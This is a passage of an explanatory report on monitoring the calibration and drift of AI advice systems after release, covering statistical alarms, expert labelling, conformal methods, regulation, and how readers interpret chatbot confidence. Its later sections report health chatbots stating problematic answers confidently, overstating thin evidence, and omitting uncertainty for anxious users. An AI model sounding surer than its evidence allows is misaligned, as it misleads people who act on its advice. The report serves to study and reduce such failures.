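A more direct test would take a model without search access, list rules that were in force at its cutoff, and ask for the probability that each still applies today. The tester could score the answers against official records and compare them with a baseline that gives every rule the same probability, based on how often such rules changed in the past. A model that beat this baseline would show that it can identify which parts of its knowledge are likely to be out of date.

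## How can calibration and drift be monitored in a system in use?

Unlike a test before release, real use comes with no answer key. A hospital soon finds out whether a patient survived an operation, but a company whose chatbot advises tenants may never hear whether a tenant's objection succeeded. Users who act on a wrong answer often don't find out that it was wrong, either. To learn how often the advice is right, the company has to pay experts to mark a sample of answers.

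The supplier may also change the model without notice. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a one-letter prompt every hour for over four months to 189 endpoints, the addresses through which developers use a model. They compared the probabilities of the reply's first token over time and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. The method costs about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, but it needs token probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on one large gateway returned.

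Their later method needs only the text of the reply. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts where the two most likely first tokens have almost exactly the same probability. At the lowest randomness setting, most prompts always produce the same first token, but these prompts sometimes produce one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model alters how often each appears. The paper also cites faults at Anthropic in 2025 that affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. Neither method shows whether the advice got worse, so a company would use them to decide when to retest the system.

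### What happened to clinical risk scores

Doctors have used statistical risk scores for decades, and their records show how calibration drifts. EuroSCORE estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes its results on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start of that period, EuroSCORE predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6% and 2.8% died, so the predicted death rate had gone from 1.4 times the actual rate to 2.7 times.

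*Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* attributes EuroSCORE's drift to rapid improvements in patients' outcomes. EuroSCORE's formula hadn't changed, so its average prediction presumably rose because surgeons were operating on older or sicker patients. QRISK, a British score, avoids some drift because its developers refit it every year.

The kidney-injury models mentioned earlier drifted in the same direction. Between 2003 and 2012, the share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and the models increasingly overestimated the risk.

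Advice is likely to drift the other way, because a model becomes overconfident when its answers are superseded. This drift is also harder to check. Hospitals already record deaths, so researchers could measure EuroSCORE's drift from existing data, but a company that gives advice has to create its own record.

### Logging, sampling and labelling

A workable scheme has five parts:

1. Log every question and answer with the date, topic, confidence, retrieved documents, model version and version of the surrounding software.
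2. Each month, draw a random sample of answers from every confidence level and topic.
3. Have experts mark the sample against the sources in force that day, without seeing the model's confidence, and save a copy of each source.
4. Keep a fixed audit set of dated questions, and rerun it after every change to the model, the prompt or the search system.
5. Follow amendments to the rules the system advises on, and test the affected questions on the day an amendment takes effect.

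The number of labelled answers limits what the company can detect. If 90 of 100 answers are right, the standard error of the accuracy is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points

If 90 of 100 answers labelled in a month are correct, the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 84% to 96%. The difference between two such months has a standard error of 4.2 points, so a real fall from 90% to 85% would often look like chance. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels. Labelling 100 answers on each of 20 topics takes over 300 hours of expert time at ten minutes per answer.

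Sampling answers by confidence level makes better use of the experts' time, but the company must weight the results by each level's share of all answers. Suppose 90% of a system's answers have high confidence and 10% have low confidence, and experts mark 100 of each. If 93 of the high-confidence answers and 60 of the low-confidence answers are right, the overall accuracy is 0.9 × 93% + 0.1 × 60%, or 89.7%. Pooling the 200 answers without weighting them would give 76.5%.

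Monitoring for rare dangerous errors requires larger samples. Even if experts find no dangerous error in 300 randomly chosen answers, the true rate could be as high as 1%.

Rerunning the audit set can detect smaller changes than comparing two monthly samples because the questions stay the same. If an update changes 20 of 500 answers from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 2 points, with a standard error of about 1.1 points. With two separate samples of 500, the standard error would be about 1.9 points. The company should also run the old version twice to see how many answers change by chance.

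Tracking amendments to the rules matters because a single change can have little effect on average accuracy. If 1% of questions depend on a rule that has just changed, and the system gets all of them wrong, its accuracy falls from 90% to 89.1%. The company would need about 18,000 labelled answers from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. A person who reads the official gazette could find the change on the day it is published and write ten questions to test the system on it.

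A language model could label far more answers than experts can, but its labels may be least reliable when rules change. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, found that the wording of the prompt or the choice of model could shift labelling results by 12 to 85 percentage points, though they studied business texts, not medical or legal ones. They also warn that even a small average error can mislead if the errors depend on what is being studied. That is a danger here because a labelling model that learned the old rule would mark a superseded answer as right, so the measured accuracy would stay steady while the advice got worse.

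### An alarm that adds up the evidence

Labelled answers arrive a few at a time, and waiting for a full monthly sample can delay the detection of a serious problem. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart updates after every label. Factories have used these charts since the 1950s to detect small, lasting changes in a process. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, adapted the chart to calibration.

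The developer first chooses a kind of miscalibration worth detecting, for example that the odds of being right have halved. An answer with 90% confidence has odds of 9 to 1. Halved, they are 4.5 to 1, a probability of about 82%. After each label, the chart compares how likely the result was under the two hypotheses:

Step = log(probability of the result if the odds have halved / probability if the confidence is still right)

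New sum = old sum + step, or 0 if that is negative

For an answer with 90% confidence, a mistake adds log(0.182/0.1), or 0.60, to the sum, and a right answer subtracts 0.10. If the first three answers are labelled wrong, right and wrong, the sum is 0.60, then 0.50, then 1.10. While the model is calibrated, right answers keep bringing the sum back towards zero. Once more than about 14% of these answers are wrong, the sum tends to rise.

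The alarm sounds when the sum crosses a limit. To set the limit, Franck and colleagues simulate thousands of histories in which every confidence figure is accurate and find the value the sum rarely exceeds. In their main simulations, they allowed a 0.5% chance of a false alarm at each step, or about one every 200 labels. When the odds had halved, the alarm took an average of 38 labels to sound.

At 100 labels a month, that would mean detecting the change in under two weeks, but also a false alarm every two months. Detection would probably take longer for a typical chatbot, because the simulation spread confidence evenly from 0 to 100%. When the odds have halved, the sum rises by an average of 0.057 per answer at 50% confidence but only 0.031 at 90%.

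Franck and colleagues also tried the chart on a classifier that tells vehicles from animals in photographs. They trained it without birds or planes, then introduced both from image 3,501 onwards. The chart had a much stricter limit in this test. It raised no alarm before the change and signalled at image 3,533. However, half of the new images showed a bird or a plane, a far bigger change than one amended rule. Two of the four versions of the chart missed the change because they were designed to detect a different kind of miscalibration. A developer who doesn't know what kind to expect has to run several charts, which increases the number of false alarms.

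### An alarm with a limit on false alarms

Repeated checking creates a problem of its own. If a developer tests calibration every day and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, at least one false alarm within a year is almost certain. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, introduced PITMonitor in March 2026 to solve this. It keeps the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm below a chosen level, such as 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. It works in four steps:

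1. Convert each outcome into a number between 0 and 1 that shows where it fell in the model's forecast. If the model gave a 30% chance to values below the one that occurred, the number is 0.3.
2. Rank the new number among all earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely.
3. Bet on the next rank, using the pattern of past ranks. If nothing has changed, the average payoff for each unit staked is exactly one unit.
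4. Reinvest the winnings, and raise the alarm when the total reaches 20.

The limit of 20 comes from a theorem about fair games. A gambler who starts with one unit has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. Nobody knows in advance when a change will come, so PITMonitor spreads its initial unit over all possible starting times. After observation t,

New total = payoff × (old total + 1/(t(t + 1)))

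The amounts 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to one, so the method never stakes more than its single unit.

Answers that are either right or wrong need an extra step because they don't fall at a point on a scale. For an answer given with 90% confidence, a developer can draw a random number between 0 and 0.1 if the answer is wrong, or between 0.1 and 1 if it is right. If the model is calibrated, the numbers drawn this way will be spread evenly from 0 to 1.

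Farran compared PITMonitor with seven other detectors on 10,000 artificial data streams, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after. The table shows three of the detectors, with delays given as average numbers of observations.

| Method | False alarms | Sudden change | Gradual change | Partial change that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2% detected, delay 77 | 96.2%, delay 189 | 96.2%, delay 1,919 |
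| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1%, delay 27 | 99.1%, delay 27 | 99.1%, delay 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 94.0%, delay 60 | 94.0%, delay 168 | 52.5%, delay 2,032 |

PITMonitor's detection and false-alarm rates add up to 100%, so it detected the change in every stream where it hadn't already raised a false alarm. ADWIN, an older method that looks for shifts in the average error, was faster and had fewer false alarms in this test. But its false-alarm guarantee covers one window of data at a time, so false alarms can build up over years of use.

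The delay of 1,919 observations is the most relevant to advice, because legal and medical changes usually affect only some questions at first. Each observation is a labelled answer, so at 100 labels a month the alarm would come after 19 months. By then, a service that handles 10,000 questions a month would have given about 190,000 answers. ADWIN's 115 observations would take five weeks at that rate. A system that learns every outcome automatically, such as one that predicts card fraud, might collect 1,919 observations in an hour.

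According to Farran, PITMonitor also raises an alarm when calibration improves, and it reacts more slowly after a long stable period. Its guarantee assumes that the numbers from the first step keep the same distribution until calibration changes. A seasonal rush of tax questions or a change in how the company picks answers for labelling could break that assumption. Nobody appears to have tested PITMonitor or the calibration chart on a language model that gives advice.

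### Can a company manage without labels?

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the main methods for estimating accuracy from unlabelled questions. Importance weighting reuses old labelled answers, giving more weight to the kinds of question that have become more common. In the earlier example of routine and complicated questions, it would detect the fall in accuracy from 90% to 82.5% without new labels. Other methods estimate accuracy from the model's confidence.

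These methods usually assume that the right answer to a given question hasn't changed. When a new rule changes the right answers, the questions and the model's confidence look the same as before, so the estimated accuracy doesn't fall, however many of the model's answers are out of date.

Even without a new rule, the estimates can be far off. In one test on image classifiers in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), estimates based on raw confidence missed the true values of two accuracy measures by an average of 40 points, compared with 8.5 for the best methods. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) estimated how well language models would do on rewritten maths problems. Its estimates were too optimistic, especially when the rewriting had changed the reasoning and not just the numbers.

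A small set of labels can reveal problems that these methods miss. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tested a signal for whether a model has watched enough of a video to answer a question. The signal's ECE was 0.10 to 0.14 on familiar data and 0.81 on an outside benchmark. With the old threshold, the signal was right 14% of the time on the outside data. Choosing a new threshold for those data, which required labels, raised this to 87%.

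Label-free methods are still worth running because they cost little and can show that people have started asking different questions. A company could then send more of those questions to its experts. But a steady estimate from these methods is not evidence that the rules have stayed the same.

### Refitting the confidence

When labels show that a model is overconfident, the quickest correction is to refit its confidence without changing its answers. Franck and colleagues do this with two numbers, one that shifts the odds and one that stretches or shrinks them. For their image classifier, this lowered a raw confidence of 99% to about 66%.

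Simple corrections suit the small samples that experts can label. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* used Platt scaling, a similar two-number method, on hospital data for this reason. More flexible methods can correct more complicated patterns of error but need more labels. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* warns that retraining a whole clinical model on recent patients alone risks overfitting, which means learning chance features of a small sample. Most companies that build on someone else's language model can't retrain it anyway.

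The labels must also come from after the change. Suppose a company refits the confidence on 200 answers from before a reform, 90% of them right, and 50 from after it, 60% of them right. The pooled accuracy is 84%, so the corrected confidence is still 24 points too high for current questions. Using only the 50 new answers removes that bias, but the accuracy estimated from them has a standard error of about 7 points.

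After an alarm, Franck and colleagues recommend finding out why the confidence no longer fits, rather than simply recalibrating and carrying on. That seems clearly right for advice. If a tenancy reform caused the errors, lowering confidence on every answer would make the system needlessly hesitant about unchanged rules, and tenants would still get the old law. The company should give the system the new statute or stop it from answering the affected questions until then.

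### Adjusting the error allowance as answers come in

Another approach, conformal prediction, gives a set of possible answers and controls how often the set misses the right one. The developer takes labelled questions, looks at the probability the model gave to each right answer, and finds a threshold that 90% of these probabilities meet. For a new question, the system returns every answer whose probability meets the threshold. The set will contain the right answer about 90% of the time, as long as new questions resemble the labelled ones and the model runs the same way.

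In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) showed how easily the second condition can fail. They ran eight small language models on the same exam questions and varied only the numerical precision and the temperature, a setting that controls how concentrated the probabilities are. When the thresholds were set under the same conditions as the test, the sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time. When the thresholds came from the 11 other combinations of settings, the average was 63.9% and the lowest was 50.8%.

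These figures are from tests at a low temperature, where the failures were concentrated. In other cases the loss was mild, or the sets contained the right answer too often. But a supplier that lowers a model's precision to save money could invalidate a company's thresholds without any change in the model's training or the law. This is a good reason to rerun the audit set even after a purely technical update.

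Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a method that keeps adjusting. It changes the error allowance *a* after every outcome:

a(t+1) = a(t) + g × (target − error)

Here the target is the error rate the developer wants, the error is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 if it didn't, and g controls the size of each adjustment. Suppose the target and the starting allowance are both 0.1 and g is 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used. If the first set misses the right answer, then

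a = 0.1 + 0.005 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.0955

The smaller allowance makes the next set larger. If that set contains the right answer, then

a = 0.0955 + 0.005 × (0.1 − 0) = 0.0960

It takes nine successes to undo one miss, so the allowance settles where about one set in ten misses.

Gibbs and Candès proved that the average error approaches the target however the data change. They tested the method on forecasts of how much share prices would swing. For the US mortgage company Fannie Mae, a fixed allowance failed in the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one stayed close to its target.

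Share prices provide an outcome every day, but labels for advice arrive slowly. With the values above, the method guarantees that the average error after T outcomes is within 181/T of the target. After 1,000 labels, the guarantee is only to within 18 percentage points. Guaranteeing one point takes 18,100 labels, or 15 years at 100 a month. This is a worst case, and the method usually does much better. A larger g makes the method adjust faster but also makes the size of the sets vary more.

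A good long-run average can also hide a group of users who get bad advice. Suppose 90% of questions are routine and their sets leave out the right answer 5% of the time, while the other 10% concern a newly reformed benefit and their sets leave it out 55% of the time. The average is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%, which meets the target, so the method would make no lasting adjustment for questions about the benefit.

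*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that no method can give an exact guarantee for every individual prompt from limited data without strong assumptions. A developer can set a separate threshold for each topic, but small topics have few labels. When *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) did this for 24 groups, each group's results were close to the target on average but varied widely between runs. Merging the groups into eight clusters made the results steadier but moved some away from the target.

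The closest test on language models comes from Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*. Their system answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and adjusts the threshold after a simulated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They ran GPT-5.4 on streams of 60,000 questions from two trivia collections, with a target error rate of 10% among the answers given. The error rate was 7.0% when a fifth of the questions came from the harder collection and 13.8% when four-fifths did.

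Whatever the mix of the two collections, the error rate was about 16% to 21% on the harder one and 5% to 7% on the easier one. People who asked the harder questions therefore never got the level of protection implied by the overall target. When Lee and colleagues switched the stream to medical exam questions, the error rate stayed close to the target, but the system abstained more often.

The right answers did not change during these tests, and the feedback was better than real users could give. It came from a small GPT-5.4 model that had seen the answer key and agreed with human markers about 92% of the time. A parent who is given an outdated dose has no answer key to check it against and may well click thumbs-up, which would train the system to answer such questions more readily. A system that gives advice would therefore need expert labels in place of most user clicks.

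### What regulators require

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release, but most of the high-risk rules don't apply yet. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the rules for uses listed in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026 but now start on 2 December 2027. The amending regulation that delayed them came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley. For AI that acts as a safety component in regulated products, including medical devices, the rules start on 2 August 2028, as HaystackID reports.

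The amendments also removed the duty to base monitoring plans on a European Commission template, according to Paul, Weiss. Companies therefore have more freedom to decide what to measure. Annex III covers uses such as credit scoring and hiring, so a chatbot that explains tenancy law to the public may not count as high-risk.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates AI in medical devices, published final guidance on change control plans in August 2025. In these plans, a manufacturer describes future updates and how it will test them. The manufacturer of an approved device can then make those updates without a new application for each one, as long as the device remains safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The guidance is not binding. Ballard Spahr (2025) advises companies to link each planned update to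 testing and monitoring procedures.

In a separate draft document covering a device's whole life, the FDA expects developers to monitor performance after release for problems such as drift, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*. Early in 2026, the final version was still on the "B-list" of the FDA's agenda. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* reports that the agency has also asked the public which performance measures to use after release and when to involve human experts. Neither the EU nor the FDA appears to have set a maximum calibration error or a deadline for detecting drift, so developers have to choose both themselves.

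## Does the person asking learn how uncertain the answer is?

A system can calculate a confidence of 60% for an answer and still write "The maximum dose is 10 ml." The reader can't tell that this statement has a 40% chance of being wrong. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, cite earlier research in which people relied on plain answers like this one even more than on answers with words such as "definitely".

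Hedging every answer also hides how uncertain each one is. Suppose a model answers 80 routine questions and gets 90% right, and answers 20 difficult ones and gets half right, so 18 of its 100 answers are wrong. If all 100 come with "please check with a professional", a reader who has time to check only 20 has to choose them at random and will find three or four errors on average. If only the difficult ones carry the warning, the reader can check those 20 and find ten.

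### Scoring words as readers understand them

A tester can score wording with the same formulas as confidence figures, after finding out what probability readers take from it:

1. Collect answers exactly as the product displays them.
2. Show them to people like its users, and ask how likely each answer is to be right.
3. Average the estimates for each phrase.
4. Compare the averages with how often the answers were right, using the Brier score or ECE.

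Suppose readers take a flat statement to mean 95% and "probably" to mean 70%. A model makes 80 flat statements, of which 64 are right, and 20 statements with "probably", of which 14 are right. The ECE of its wording is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.12. If the model's internal confidence was 80% for the first group and 70% for the second, its internal ECE is 0, so the whole error comes from the wording.

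In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) had native speakers of seven languages read answers that GPT-5 mini wrote with varying degrees of certainty. The readers gave the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to be expressing. In English, the average range was 23 percentage points wide. Ordinary readers probably disagree more than these annotators did, because the team excluded people whose readings were far from the intended level, including three of the ten Hindi speakers. The annotators judged how sure the AI sounded, not how likely they thought the answer was to be right, and a patient may doubt a chatbot even when it sounds certain.

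Other ways to assign probabilities to phrases take less work. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses probabilities from a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 common expressions, and *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) has another language model assign them. The second method measures how a model interprets a phrase, so a tester would first need to check that people interpret it the same way.

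Terranova and colleagues spread each hedged answer over several confidence bins, according to the range of probabilities that readers gave its wording. Their ECE therefore penalises vagueness as well as overconfidence. If readers take a phrase to mean anything from 60% to 80%, and 70% of the answers that use it are right, the ECE is 0.05 even though the phrase is accurate on average. This is because half the weight falls in a bin five points too low and half in a bin five points too high.

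Even with that penalty, verbal hedges were better calibrated than stated percentages when the team tested 23 versions of open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among repeated answers. In a smaller test without answer options, hedges had an ECE of 0.49 and token probabilities 0.54, so neither would have been much use to a reader.

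Rathi and colleagues found that GPT-4o (2024) was wrong in 11% of its strongly worded answers in English and 18% in Mandarin. Its overall error rate in English was about 19%, so strong wording was a weak sign that an answer was right. For two Llama 3.1 models, accuracy was about the same whether the wording was weak, moderate or strong, so readers couldn't use the wording to judge how likely an answer was to be right.

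Translating a hedge can also change its effect. GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, but bilingual participants were more likely to ignore a hedge in Japanese. They had to choose between relying on an answer to a hard geography question and looking it up.

### Do scores and hedges change what people decide?

*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2025) found that people who read models' default explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates moved closer to the true accuracy, and they could better tell right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

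Better decisions are harder to achieve. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 US graduates without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw either a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on uncertain words.

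| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the AI | Final answer right | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Score for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Shading made people agree with the AI more, perhaps because an answer with few red words looks as if someone has checked it. Both kinds of score made people less sure of their own answers. Scores for each step also reduced checking, with a link-click rate of 32% compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty. People in every group accepted about half of the wrong answers.

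This is weak evidence that showing uncertainty can't work. The researchers chose not to select answers with accurate uncertainty scores because they wanted to reflect current models, which are often overconfident when wrong. Readers can't use a score to find errors if wrong answers also get high confidence. The groups were also so small that the study could have missed a real improvement of five percentage points. Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to a signal that did carry information, which may explain why their participants got better at spotting errors.

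Other experiments found small effects. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people did a fact-checking task. They were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Explaining the reasons for the uncertainty made no difference to their confidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that the AI's displayed confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer.

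In the largest experiment, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026, *When Should I Trust This?*) showed 5,151 people answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine with a confidence label, a percentage, information about sources, or no added information. Showing confidence or sources had a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy the chatbot seemed, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. This matters little, because a confidence label is only useful before readers know whether the answer is right. People were sceptical of medical answers whatever the label. The experiment measured impressions, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have acted differently.

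The team's interviews with eight chatbot users suggest one reason the effects are small. Some took "85% confidence" to mean the chance that the answer was right, but others thought it meant that 85% of the answer was accurate, or that 85% of it came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Even a perfectly calibrated percentage can mislead someone who misreads it in one of these ways.

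*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested general warnings in a preregistered experiment with 500 people, comparing a standard disclaimer with more detailed explanations of the risks. The explanations lowered trust in AI for health information by 0.45 standard deviations, and more when they were specific to health, but they didn't make people more confident about when to rely on it. Trust fell more among people who knew less about AI, with no matching change in this confidence.

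None of these experiments isolated the effect of showing a source's date or of refusing to answer, both of which matter for outdated advice. A reader who sees "guideline from 2017" has a reason to look for a newer one, even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. A refusal might send people to a pharmacist, or to a website less reliable than the model.

### Chatbots in the hands of the public

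Bean, Payne and colleagues tested language models as medical assistants for the general public in a randomized, preregistered trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. According to daily.dev's *AI health tech is booming. The cures are not*, people who used the models to assess symptoms did no better than those who searched the web, and identified the right condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. Reiter (2026) points out in *AI in Healthcare*, however, that the models did very well when they received the query directly.

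Gaps in the models' medical knowledge therefore can't explain most of the failure. Most of it arose in the conversation, from what people typed, what the model wrote back or what they took from it. The trial's main comparison shows that a calibration score from exam questions is a poor guide to the decisions people make after a conversation, but not how much it would have helped to word uncertainty better.

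### What audits of health chatbots found

In February 2025, Tiller and colleagues put 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance to each of five chatbots. They published the results in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic*, 30% of the 250 answers were somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic, meaning that someone who followed them without professional guidance could come to harm or choose an ineffective treatment. In June 2026, a doctor wrote about the study in an Irish Times column, *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026).

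The chatbots wrote with consistent confidence and few caveats, and refused only two questions. Readers can't use tone to find the bad answers if it hardly changes while half the answers are problematic. But the lack of caveats wasn't always a fault, because the questions had clear, evidence-based answers. For example, a chatbot asked about a useless cancer cure should say firmly that it doesn't work.

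The 50% figure probably doesn't describe ordinary use today. The researchers worded the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation, and PsyPost lists the ChatGPT version as 3.5, from 2022. Open-ended questions, most of which asked for lists, produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. Naked Capitalism's *Half of AI Health Answers Are Wrong Even Though They Sound Convincing* (2026) notes that newer or paid versions may do better, but that most people use free versions and don't word their questions carefully.

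Newer audits have more encouraging results on accuracy. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* (November 2026) found that 8 of 44 answers about a wrist injury contained an inaccurate or misleading statement. None of those 8 came from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity, and none of the 44 was potentially harmful. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* (July 2026) found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 rejected all 11 myths tested, even when the user seemed to believe them.

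Audits rarely check whether chatbots express uncertainty about the answers that are likely to be wrong. *Evaluation of the performance of large language models*, a 2026 audit of answers about multiple sclerosis, credited ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok with indicating uncertainty, and Copilot with doing so partially. A chatbot could pass that check even if it hedged only its correct answers. The audit also found that ChatGPT and Grok didn't give the date of their information, which a reader would need to judge whether it was still current.

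Models may also fail to mention uncertainty when people most need to know about it. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious.

### Does AI overstate thin evidence?

McNeil (2026) argues in *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?* that chatbots sound as sure about questions with little research behind them as about settled ones. McNeil founded Metafact because health evidence is hard to weigh from search results. The paper is a commentary that combines a measured finding with an argument nobody has properly tested.

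In a random sample of Cochrane reviews covering 1,567 health interventions, only about one in ten interventions had high-certainty evidence on the main outcome. The best evidence was of moderate certainty for 30%, low for 34% and very low for 24%. One argument is that a model learns from how much people have written about a claim rather than from how good the studies were, so its confidence doesn't fall when the evidence is weak.

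McNeil supports this with the *BMJ Open* audit, in which about a quarter of the answers on vaccines and cancer were problematic, compared with two-thirds on the other topics. But that audit used questions with clear answers, so it can't show how chatbots respond when the right answer is "nobody knows yet". Mistral 24B's outdated answer about probiotics fits the argument better, but one answer from an older model doesn't establish a general pattern.

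A researcher could run a fairly simple direct test by taking questions from Cochrane reviews at each level of certainty, collecting chatbots' answers and asking readers how sure each answer sounds. If readers thought the answers sounded as sure when the evidence was of very low certainty as when it was of high certainty, McNeil would be right. The test would need to score confidence separately from whether the answer favoured the treatment, since strong evidence can also show that a treatment doesn't work.

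### When more hedging makes advice worse

The usual objection to more hedging is that people ask for advice because they have to decide something, and an answer full of qualifications doesn't help them decide. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) provides some evidence for this. It found that measures to reduce overreliance on language models generally also made people reject more good advice. A chatbot that hedges everything does harm if it leads a parent to ignore a correct warning about an overdose.

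But this is an objection to vague hedging, not to expressing uncertainty. Take the German tenant who wants to object to a notice of termination by email. A model whose knowledge ends in mid-2024 could answer in three ways:

- "Your objection must be a letter signed by hand." This is out of date and sounds certain.
- "Tenancy law is complex, so you may wish to consult a lawyer." This is safe for the developer and almost no help to the tenant.
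- "In mid-2024, the law required a letter signed by hand. The current text of section 574b of the Civil Code will show whether it still does. If you have time, send a signed letter anyway."

The third answer is hardly longer than the others, but it identifies the uncertain part, explains what would settle it and suggests a step that is safe under either rule. It doesn't need a percentage, but the model, or the software around it, has to recognise that this kind of rule can change and that the model's knowledge is old.

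Showing people which part of an answer is uncertain may not be enough. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, the scores for each step did this, and people checked less. Some may have treated the scores as a substitute for checking. An answer that names the document to check might avoid this, but that needs its own experiment, with one group reading a general warning and another reading what to check and where. The experiment should measure whether people end up following the right rule, since trust can rise or fall without any change in what they do.
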